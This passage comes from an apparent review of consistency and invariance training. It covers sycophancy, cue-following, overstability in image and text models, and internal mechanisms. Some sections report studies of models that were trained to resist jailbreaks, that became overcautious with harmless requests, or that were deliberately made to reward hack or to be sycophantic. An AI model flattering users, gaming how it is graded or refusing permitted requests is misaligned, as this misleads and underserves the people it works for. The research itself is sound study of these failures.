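| Model's own earlier answer is wrong | 33 | 32 | 25 |
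| Examples where a good bet always wins | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two responses | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Compared with the control, training reduced the effect of the trained cue by 13 points and that of the other cues by 11 on average, a transfer ratio of 0.85. This ratio overstates the transfer because the other cues initially had much larger effects. Proportionally, the reduction was 81% for the trained cue and 29% for the others. That is still substantial transfer, and the control rules out extra training as its cause.

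Varying the training cue reduced the effect of untrained cues more than training on a single version did. Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the cue, a negated version and several positions in the prompt. This varied training reduced the average effect of the untrained cues by 37% from its original level, compared with 20% for a single version and 12% for the control. Wang and Bansal had seen the same benefit when they varied the position of their distractors.

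Training did not reduce sensitivity to the order of two responses. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because order adds no text for a model to learn to ignore. Training also did not make answers more consistent when the question was reworded. Across ten paraphrases of each question, the entropy of GPT-3.5's answers, which would be zero if they were perfectly consistent, was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control.

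Every cue that training helped with was material in the prompt that drew the model away from its own answer. GPT-3.5 seems to have learned to discount such material rather than to respond to a question's meaning however it is phrased. Wu and colleagues' reward model, trained on paraphrases, also did better when the prompt contained a response it was supposed to ignore. Training on rewording may therefore transfer to inserted text more easily than the reverse, although the two models do different jobs.

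The learned behavior also carried over to tasks where it was wrong. On tasks that mostly require repeating a user's mistakes, such as copying a text exactly with its errors, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The control scored 49.5%, so extra training alone explains less than half of the drop.

### Newer models and internal activity

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They also tried a version that trains the model's internal activity on the text after the cue to match the original model's activity on the same text when the cue is absent. The table shows how often each model avoided *sycophancy*, here the tendency to adopt a wrong answer suggested by the user.

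| Model | Before | Trained on responses | Trained on internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Gemini, the strongest model, gained the least. The test questions came from a benchmark the models weren't trained on, but the cue was the same kind as in training, so these gains show near transfer.

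Using each model's own responses as targets made a large difference to accuracy. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on responses that the much older GPT-3.5 had written for the same purpose, its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own responses, it scored 89.1%.

Even when the cue stays the same, a fix can reduce the bias on one set of questions and increase it on another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes an attempt to remove reward models' internal signal for agreeing with the user. In one model, wrong suggestions then overturned correct judgements less often on MMLU (36%, down from 50%) but more often on maths problems (89%, up from 76%).

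Irpan and colleagues also trained models to refuse harmful requests hidden inside *jailbreaks*, text meant to get around a model's refusals. Training Gemini on responses reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%. The set included both familiar and new kinds of attack, and the researchers don't report results for each separately, so we can't tell how much of the benefit was far transfer.

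It also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. On one test of such requests, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Training on internal activity kept this share at 95.2% but reduced the attacks' success rate only to 52.2%. Irpan and colleagues chose settings that balanced the two aims on other data, and some settings made both effects milder. They expect adding harmless requests to the training would help, but warn that models may learn to ignore too much.

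### Moving the cue and making it correct

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four such methods using the same data. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with a suggested answer that always came before the question. All four methods reduced that cue's influence on the models, but they had less effect on five other kinds of cue. Chua and colleagues' method barely changed Llama's response to those other cues.

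Moving the trained cue also weakened most of the fixes. Gupta and colleagues compared cues at different positions that had influenced the original Llama about equally. Training on internal activity removed 82% of the effect of wrong cues placed before the answer options, but only 17% when they came after. This helps explain why Chua and colleagues, who varied the position, found broader transfer, though they also used a different model and trained it on step-by-step reasoning.

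A reinforcement learning method rewards a model for choosing the suggested option about as often with the cue as without it. This method held up much better on Llama and seemed to do so on Gemma, but the trained Gemma answered D to 54% of questions without a cue. A model that nearly always answers D will appear to resist any suggestion of A, B or C. Under a stricter count that allows for this, the method removed only 18% of the effect of cues placed just after the options.

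Gupta and colleagues then took questions that a model got wrong without help and suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, with about the same drop for right suggestions as for wrong ones.

That is a reasonable lesson from the training data, where the suggestion was right for only 239 of 1,213 questions, no better than a random guess among four options. A suggestion doesn't change the right answer, so ignoring it also counts as invariance. But people who suggest an answer often know something about the subject, and in those cases a model that doesn't know the answer would do better to use the suggestion.

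## When a model becomes consistent but wrong

A model that learns to ignore differences in wording may also learn to ignore words that decide the answer. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a pair of questions about when two cars will meet. The cars leave cities 300 km apart at the same time, one at 60 km/h and the other at 70 km/h. They meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130) if they drive towards each other, but never meet if they drive away from each other. In the original Chinese, the two questions differ by one word.

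Suppose a tester writes ten paraphrases of each question. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) measures consistency as the share of paraphrases that get the most common answer, averaged over questions. Here are the scores of two invented models.

| Model | "Towards each other" | "Away from each other" | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "2.3 hours" to all ten | "2.3 hours" to all ten | 100% | 50% |
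| B | "2.3 hours" to nine | "They never meet" to nine | 90% | 90% |

Model A has a perfect consistency score because it treats both questions as the same. Training can have a similar effect. Hejabi and colleagues' majority-vote method raised agreement on the word-sense dataset, but F1 fell.

### Treating too much as equivalent

Let $B(x)$ be the set of inputs to which a model gives the same answer as it gives to $x$, and let $C(x)$ be the set of inputs that have the same right answer as $x$. If the model answers $x$ correctly, it is wrong on every input that is in $B(x)$ but not in $C(x)$. Adding inputs to $B(x)$ therefore makes the model more robust if they are in $C(x)$, but adds errors if they are not.

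*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows this for images. Adversarial training teaches a model to give the correct label of a picture $x$ to every picture within some distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest picture with a different correct label. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a model that meets the training goal must mislabel that nearest picture. A smaller $\varepsilon$ avoids this error, but the model may still change its answer on more distant pictures that have the same correct label as $x$.

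A single distance measure can prevent both kinds of error only if every picture is closer to all pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure with this property is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could label a new picture by copying the label of the nearest labeled picture. No simple rule for editing text is likely to have this property either.

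Networks can be too invariant even without robustness training. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that they could change what almost any MNIST or ImageNet picture depicted without changing a network's internal activity. They attributed this partly to the standard training loss. In a follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) found that adversarially trained networks were more prone to this weakness than ordinary ones.

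Tramèr and colleagues measured the difference on handwritten digits. For each digit, they found a similar image of a different digit and copied over some of the differences. For example, they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Forty people then labelled the results. The table shows how often each network agreed with people on the images where people saw a new digit. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

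| Network | A few pixels changed (about 26 on average) | All pixels changed by up to 0.3 | All pixels changed by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against $L_\infty$ changes of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained against $L_2$ changes | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Both trained networks did worse than the ordinary one in every column, including on kinds of change they hadn't trained on. Excessive invariance spread beyond the trained range more readily than robustness did. A network trained against changes of 0.3 had little resistance to ordinary attacks of 0.4, but one trained against changes of only 0.2 did worse than an ordinary network on digits that changes of 0.3 or more had turned into different digits. A model can therefore learn to ignore changes that alter the label, even if every perturbation it trained on preserved the label.

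A model can be wrong even when its consistency is mathematically proven. One network was proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. On 100 images altered within that limit, it kept the original label on 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On 50 images that a researcher altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the right label never changes within the limit.

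Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal these errors because MNIST contains few images that lie between two digits. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training data made networks' labels match people's more often, but networks trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

### Swapped names and antonyms

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, looked for the same failure in text. They used a BERT model trained on a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. They asked it what Fort Caroline was renamed to after a Spanish attack, and it correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", it gave the same answer with 99% confidence.

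Welbl and colleagues searched through such name swaps and found at least one that raised BERT's confidence in its original answer for 54.7% of the questions it had answered. They checked 100 of these swaps and found that 84 had changed the correct answer or made the question unanswerable. This BERT model had no robustness training, so the result shows how overstable a model can be before such training.

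In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) compared models with and without robustness training on language inference and duplicate-question detection. In one example, BERT correctly labeled a question about the difference between analog and digital systems and a reworded version of it as duplicates. After "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of the questions, BERT still labeled them duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

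The table gives their results for language inference. A synonym attack succeeds if swapping synonyms changes a correct answer. An antonym attack succeeds if a correct answer stays the same after one word is replaced with its opposite. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Training | Synonym attacks that succeeded | Antonym attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
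| BERT | Random synonyms | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT | Synonyms chosen to mislead the model | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | Random synonyms | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | Synonyms chosen to mislead the model | 19.8% | 56.8% |

Training on random synonyms made both models much more robust to synonyms but also more overstable. Ordinary accuracy barely changed for BERT and fell by 1.6 points for RoBERTa, so the usual benchmark would have shown little sign of the problem. The milder method improved synonym robustness less but left antonym errors almost unchanged, so some robustness is evidently possible without this increase in overstability.

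Some of the increase in antonym errors may be harmless, because replacing a word with its opposite doesn't always change the right answer, and a model that rightly ignores such a swap still counts as failing. The synonyms were imperfect too. The researchers chose words with similar vectors, which reflect the contexts that words appear in, and words with different meanings often appear in similar contexts. If some swaps changed the right answer, the training included the wrongly labelled examples that Alavi warns about. The effect also depended on the test. When Chen and colleagues added or removed "not" instead of using antonyms, synonym training increased errors on duplicate questions but had no clear effect on language inference.

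### Agreement on a bad habit

Consistency training can also reinforce a model's existing bad behavior. To study this, Africa and Mani fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways. They then measured how often the models misbehaved before and after consistency training.

One habit was sycophancy. The models trained on conversations in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers, always correctly, and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user gave a wrong answer, such as 8 for 48 and 18 (the right answer is 6). A model that still confirms the answer is overstable, because its reply should have changed when the user's answer did.

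The other habits were:

- reward hacking, or gaming the way a task is graded
- emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples such as risky financial advice leads to bad behaviour more widely
- a shortcut in restaurant reviews, where mentions of "ambiance" went with particular ratings in training but not in the test.

Five of the seven methods trained the model on new answers it wrote itself. In one, the model wrote three answers and kept the one it was most confident in. In another, it generated answers in several ways and a separate small model chose among them. A third kept an answer only if it agreed with one in another format. In the last two of the five, the model revised its own draft or graded its own answer. The remaining two methods were Chua and colleagues' method and the version that matches internal activity.

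The next table shows the results. If a method had no systematic effect, misbehaviour would fall in about half the runs.

| Habit | Runs in which it became less common | Average change, Chua and colleagues' method | Average change, matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Shortcut in reviews | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
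| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Training a model to agree with itself reduced two habits and usually increased sycophancy. It had no reliable effect on the shortcut, a cue that the training didn't specifically target, as one would expect if coverage determines which shortcuts disappear. This last result is the most relevant to evaluation artifacts.

Africa and Mani's theory concerns methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If higher-scoring answers are more often bad, selection makes bad behaviour more common, and generating more answers makes this worse. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always score higher than honest ones. With three answers, the method keeps a sycophantic one unless all three are honest, so the rate of sycophancy rises to 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. If sycophantic answers always score lower, the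 method keeps one only when all three are sycophantic, and the rate falls to 0.6³, or 22%.

Scores were only weakly related to misbehaviour, and for reward hacking, generating a single answer worked about as well as choosing among several. Selection therefore can't explain most of the effects. Africa and Mani think the main cause is retraining models on answers whose overall style differs from their previous output.

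A control supports part of this account. When models trained on their own single answer to each prompt, with no selection or revision, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy barely changed (−0.7). Choosing the most confident answer raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and revising a draft raised it by 7.8. But letting an outside reward model choose the answers also increased sycophancy, so selecting for self-agreement isn't the only kind of selection that has this effect.

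They also suggest that consistency training entrenches habits that stay stable when a prompt changes and removes those that don't. Their evidence is that the training answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But a difference between two models doesn't show how stable either model's behaviour is when a prompt changes.

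The effect of consistency training depended heavily on the starting model. It raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base Llama models but left it almost unchanged (−0.2) in versions already trained to follow instructions. This also explains why Irpan and colleagues got good results with the same two methods. Their models usually answered clean prompts well, so those answers were good training targets, whereas Africa and Mani's sycophantic models often produced bad ones. It is unclear how far these results apply to released models, because the researchers deliberately introduced the bad habits and the effects varied widely between runs.

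### Familiar questions with new answers

Several recent tests take questions that models probably saw in training and alter them so that the right answer changes. Yan and colleagues did this with 158 simple text problems, including the one about the cars. OpenAI's o1 scored 86% on the originals and 30% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23%. Telling models that the question contained no mistakes and to take it literally raised o1's score to 41%, so o1 may have treated some changes as typing errors. About a fifth of the altered problems had no solution, which also made them harder.

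*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports the same pattern for 149 variations on 25 well-known logic puzzles. Eleven models were almost perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the variations, often repeating solutions that no longer applied. In *LastingBench* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku gave the original answer to 40% of questions from one benchmark even after a rewrite contradicted the original meaning.

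Newer models had the problem too. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered riddles. People did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5%, compared with 50.5% on the originals.

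Extended reasoning might have helped the models notice the change, but they answered without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop, so the failure varies in severity among strong models. Memorization seems to be an important cause. The more closely a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to answer the original correctly and the altered version incorrectly.

None of these four tests compares a model before and after robustness training, so they can't show whether that training makes models more overstable. No published study appears to have made this comparison for a current large language model trained only on meaning-preserving changes. Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it used much older and smaller models.

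### Training on changes that matter

Overstability is avoidable if training also includes changes that alter the answer. Chen and colleagues added a loss that compares each sentence pair $x$ with a synonym version $x_s$ and an antonym version $x_a$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; d(x,x_s) + m - d(x,x_a)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the network's internal representations, and $m$ is a margin. The loss is zero only when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least $m$. On language inference, training with this loss reduced the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT from 57.5% to 34.3% and of synonym attacks from 36.6% to 25.7%, without lowering ordinary accuracy. Training on random synonyms alone reduced the success rate of synonym attacks further, to 10.6%, so developers still have to balance robustness to synonyms against sensitivity to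 antonyms.

Welbl and colleagues trained BERT on questions with swapped names, which they labelled unanswerable. The attack success rate fell from 54.7% to 18.9%, or to 20.7% with names that hadn't appeared in training. Overall F1 stayed at 76.5, but F1 on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2, so part of what BERT learned was to reply "no answer" more often.

The model had also learned something more useful, because its F1 on Jia and Liang's distractor test, where every question has an answer, rose from 66.0 to 70.3. Training on edits that changed a question's meaning had helped modestly with a very different kind of edit, which changes the paragraph but preserves its meaning.

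*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence. Aarnes and Setty trained models to judge whether evidence supports a claim containing a number. If the evidence gives an unemployment rate of 3.5%, a claim of "three point five percent" is still true, but "six percent" is false. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on claims that were true before any editing.

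| Training | Unaltered claims | Edited, still true | Edited, now false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 84.9% | 62.8% |
| Unaltered claims only | 95.8% | 95.8% | 8.7% |
| Random replacement numbers | 94.7% | 58.9% | 80.6% |
| All six kinds of edit, correctly labelled | 93.2% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

After training on unaltered claims, the model looked almost perfectly robust to meaning-preserving edits, yet it accepted over 90% of the claims that an edit had made false. Aarnes and Setty suggest this happened because the training data contained no plausible claims whose numbers contradicted the evidence. Training on random replacement numbers caused the opposite problem, and the model tended to reject changed numbers even when they were right. Only the full mixture, which paired edits that preserve the answer with edits that change it, did well on all three kinds of claim.

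One kind of edit replaced the number in a claim with "#" symbols. These claims were labeled false, which is debatable because a claim with a missing number isn't necessarily false. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 17% on them, but 86% to 93% on four kinds of edit that changed the number itself. The debatable label doesn't explain the low scores of the model trained on unaltered claims, which got at most 12.5% on every kind of edit.

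The new skill didn't extend to changes in the evidence. On claims where a revised Wikipedia sentence changed the verdict, the model trained on all six kinds of edit scored 78.4%, compared with 91.0% for the untrained model. The trained model accepted $24.9 million as support for a claim of "more than $25 million", apparently because it checked only whether the numbers were close. It gained 34.9 points on claims that an edit had made false but lost 12.6 points when the evidence changed, a transfer ratio of about −0.4.

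Training on both kinds of change removed the conflict. The resulting model scored about 98% on each test, slightly better than models trained on either kind alone. When the two versions in a pair differed only by a number in the evidence, it judged both correctly 97% of the time, up from 84% before training. A model that gave the same answer to both versions would have scored zero on these pairs.

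## What changes inside the network

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models' answers, which can't always show whether training stopped a model from using a cue or only led it to give other information more weight. A model whose answers no longer change with option order may have stopped using position, or may still use it but rely more on the content. The difference matters on unfamiliar questions, where the content may be harder to interpret but position is just as easy to detect, so a model that still uses position may be swayed by it again.

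Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, explain why augmentation doesn't guarantee invariance, even if it includes every member of a perturbation family. With pictures in four orientations, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac14\sum_{k=0}^{3}\ell\big(f(R_k x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a training picture, $y_i$ its label, $R_k$ a rotation by $k$ quarter turns, $f$ the network and $\ell$ the loss. Invariance is the much stronger condition that $f(R_k x)=f(x)$ for every picture $x$, including pictures unlike any in training.

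In an invented example, each picture has four pixels, one per corner. A picture is "lit" if one corner has brightness 1 and "dark" if all four are at 0. The network has a detector for each corner, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and answers "lit" when any of them fires. It classifies every training picture correctly in every orientation, so training does little to make the thresholds equal. But if a new picture has one corner at 0.5 and the rest at 0, the network answers "lit" in two orientations and "dark" in the other two.

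A linear model can't fail this way if its loss is strictly convex. Suppose its best weights differed between corners. Rotating them would give a second model with the same average loss, and averaging the two models' weights would give a third with a lower loss, so the original weights couldn't have been the best. The four weights must therefore be equal, which makes the model invariant on all pictures. Deep networks have no such guarantee. One remedy is to run the network on all four orientations and average the outputs, as Liusie and colleagues did with option orders.

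*The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) uses the same averaged loss to bound the difference between a model's error on its training examples and on new ones. Larger transformations can make the model depend less on individual examples, but they also move the training data further from the original data. The bound concerns new examples from the original source, so it doesn't cover invariance on other kinds of data.

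### Rotated digits and rotated clothes

Lyle and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits in four orientations and tested them on pictures of clothing. As training went on, rotating a digit changed the networks' outputs less, but rotating a picture of clothing changed them more.

Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, compared three ways of making a five-layer network invariant to the same rotations: augmentation, an added penalty on changes in the network's raw output scores (a form of consistency training), and weight-tying, which builds invariance into the network by sharing weights across orientations. They also mapped the pixels that most affected each answer, rotated the maps back to a common orientation and measured their similarity, where 1 means identical.

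| Method | Accuracy on rotated digits | Change in raw scores under rotation | Similarity of important pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation with penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Weight-tying | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |

The augmented networks were almost as accurate as the weight-tied ones, but they relied on different parts of a digit in different orientations, much like the four corner detectors. When Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits into images of clothing, invariance from augmentation deteriorated quickly, while invariance from the other two methods held up.

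The penalty cost six points of accuracy, though Moskalev and colleagues had deliberately made it strong enough to bring the similarity to at least 0.95. It also made the networks less sensitive to changes in the input generally, not just to rotations. Their proof for a linear network with weights $W$ covers only part of this. If training minimises the penalty alone for a picture $x$ and its rotated copy $Gx$, the weights at time $t$ are

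$$W(t) = W(0)\,e^{-\epsilon\epsilon^{\top}t},\qquad \epsilon = x-Gx$$

This removes the response to the difference between the two pictures without affecting the response to any change perpendicular to that difference. The proof therefore shows that the penalty can't increase the network's greatest sensitivity, but the evidence for a general loss of sensitivity comes from experiments. That loss could lead to overstability.

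Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, reached a more favourable conclusion about augmentation. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, on digits in eight orientations. Their main measure is

$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{1}{|D|\,|G|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{g\in G}\big\|h(gx)-\bar h(x)\big\|$$

where $D$ is the set of test pictures, $G$ the set of rotations, $h$ gives the network's internal features just before its final classification step, $\bar h(x)$ is their average over rotations of $x$, and $M$ is the average distance between the features of different pictures. Dividing by $M$ prevents a network from looking invariant just because all its features are small. On unfamiliar pictures, the augmented networks had far more invariant features than untrained networks did, and were only slightly behind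 networks with built-in rotation symmetry.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Moskalev and colleagues compared the augmented networks with weight-tied networks and with the same augmented networks' performance on digits, while Kvinge and colleagues' most favourable comparison was with untrained networks. Kvinge and colleagues also measured how much the final answer probabilities changed, which is similar to one of Moskalev and colleagues' measures. On this measure, they too found that augmented networks were less invariant on unfamiliar pictures than networks with built-in symmetry. Differences in architecture and test pictures may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

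Untrained networks did best on the answer probabilities, probably because they hardly respond to any input. Kvinge and colleagues warn that the same insensitivity could explain apparent invariance on images very different from the training data.

They also found that learned and built-in invariance arise differently. In networks with built-in symmetry, rotating a picture also rotates the activity in the intermediate layers. Ordinary networks didn't get closer to this behavior during training, and their invariance appeared only towards the end of the network. The built-in symmetry wasn't perfect, perhaps because turning a grid of pixels by 45 degrees requires estimating new pixel values. Reordering answer options requires no such estimates, which is why set-based prompting can guarantee invariance.

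### Useful features with too little weight

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the features it should be using. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a network trained on pictures of birds whose backgrounds always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on pictures with mixed backgrounds but 94% when the birds were against plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%, so the first network had learned to recognise birds almost as well.

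The last layer of such a network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues refit only these weights, using a small set of pictures in which the background did not predict the bird. For networks first trained on pictures whose background matched the bird 95% of the time, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy on data like the training set fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The same method raised the worst-group accuracy of a BERT model that detects toxic comments from 55.6% to 70.1%.

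The earlier layers stayed the same, so any information they had extracted about the background still reached the last layer. A network can therefore stop using a cue while still representing it, so finding the cue in its internal activity doesn't show that its answer depends on the cue.

Retraining the last layer works only if the network has already learned the useful features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a digit above a car or truck, where the digit always predicted the right answer. They couldn't recover the distinction between cars and trucks well from that network, which fits Alavi's poor result when retraining the last layer on cats and dogs. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) also reports that shortcut learning in image networks isn't confined to any single layer.

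### Old computations after fine-tuning

Augmentation usually happens during fine-tuning, after pretraining has taught a language model many skills and habits. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue that fine-tuning often adds a thin "wrapper" around existing computations instead of replacing them.

Researchers pretrained a small transformer to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, there was always exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its ability to count a's.

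They also fine-tuned story-writing models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to use twists again. One model wrote twists in 12% of its stories before retraining, 56% after 30 steps and 69% after 300. A model that had never learned to write twists also started at 12% but reached only 31% after 30 steps and 44% after 300. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so the samples may have been very small, but the training losses showed the same pattern. Higher learning rates changed the old computations more in some cases, so fine-tuning doesn't always produce a wrapper.

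Khan, P and Shaik (2026) tested more directly in *Deneb-Vritra* whether augmentation removes a cue or outweighs it. They used Laya, the small model from Khan and L's experiment on option order. Each answer option has a name, such as "billing", and a description, and Laya is supposed to choose by the description. They moved each name to a different description and counted how often Laya picked the option with the right name but the wrong description.

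Ordinary fine-tuning left this rate at 58.8%. Adding copies with altered names to the training data reduced it to 10.9%. Replacing names with letters or random strings hardly helped by itself (51.6%, within the range of repeated ordinary runs), while moving names to the wrong descriptions reduced the rate to 6.8%. Alavi's additive rule explains this well. If names are only ever correct or meaningless, the model can still rely on every meaningful name. Moving names to the wrong descriptions gives it examples where relying on the name leads to the wrong answer.

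To see what remained inside the network, Khan and colleagues blocked parts of its *attention*, the mechanism a transformer uses to pass information between words. Laya scores each option at a marker placed in front of it, so they blocked attention from those markers to either the names or the descriptions. The table shows how often the model then followed the name on a sample of 320 questions.

| What the markers could not read | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with altered names |
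|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 66.9% | 11.2% |
| Names, in four middle layers | 16.2% | 4.7% |
| Descriptions, in the same layers | 86.2% | 55.9% |
| Descriptions, in all 28 layers | 88.1% | 68.8% |

With the descriptions blocked, the model trained on altered names went back to following names more than half the time. Khan and colleagues conclude that it still read the names but that the descriptions influenced it more. They are right, but falling back on names isn't necessarily a fault. Without a description, the name is the best evidence left, and a person would probably use it too. The last row also suggests that training did more than strengthen the influence of descriptions, since even with descriptions blocked, the model followed names less often than the ordinary model did.

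The benefit carried over fairly well to new sets of options. In models trained on only two of the four sets, altered names reduced name-following from 53.7% to 9.2% on those two and from 68.2% to 27.3% on the others. The transfer ratio is 0.92 when calculated from the percentage-point drops, but the relative reduction was 83% on the trained sets and 60% on the others. This is near transfer, because the test still consisted of moving names. All the questions were synthetic.

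Other researchers have tried to remove shortcuts after training. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) split a model's weight changes from fine-tuning into components and discarded the smaller ones. On toxic comments, this reduced the performance gap caused by a shortcut by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) describes deleting neurons from a single layer to improve performance on multiple-choice tasks. But deleting the parts of a network that support a shortcut on one dataset may leave the model with other ways to use it.

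### How language models choose a letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a language model has to choose an option and then produce its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B do this in separate stages. The researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. Just after the last option, a probe could predict which option in the list the model would choose. Probes could predict the letter only later, close to the point where the model answers.

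They checked this by reassigning the letters while keeping the options in the same order. In the fox question, "hen house" might stay first but become option C. At the end of the list, the probe still identified the first option as the choice but could no longer predict its letter. Near the answer, it could predict the letter but no longer identify the option's position.

Reordering the options could change a model's answer in two ways. The model might choose a different option, or it might choose the same option both times but attach the wrong letter to it. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) identifies a preference for particular letters as one reason a model can attach the wrong one. Training that fixes this second problem would make the score a better measure of what the model knows without improving its reading of the question.

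The second stage may also depend on the letters being in their usual order. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind model, and found *attention heads*, separate units of attention within a layer, that promote the correct letter. These heads seemed to use both an option's position in the list and its letter. Wong and colleagues found position and letter mixed together in Qwen3-8B, but less so in Llama. This could help explain why the models trained with PA-GRPO behaved differently when only the letters or only the order changed.

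None of these studies compares a model before and after training on shuffled options, so it is unclear which stage the training affects. The closest evidence concerns misleading cues. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied four kinds, including a user's suggested answer and an irrelevant fact about one option. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they replaced the outputs of eight attention heads with those from the same prompt without the cue. This reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cues had changed, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads.

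These heads already existed after pretraining. Copying the pretrained model's weights for such heads into the finished chat model barely changed how often it followed cues. Later training seemed mainly to affect when and how strongly the model used them. The final reinforcement learning stage strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. Swapping attention patterns in six middle layers between checkpoints from before and after this stage moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's sensitivity to suggested answers.

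If training can turn these heads up, debiasing might work by turning them down, but this experiment studied training that made the bias worse. Manually cutting attention to the cue by 90% in Gemma-2-2b removed 75% of the added wrong answers, but also 76% of the benefit when the suggestion was right. Gupta and colleagues had found the same lack of selectivity in their consistency training experiments. Outside multiple choice, these heads played only a modest role.

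### What hidden states can show about understanding

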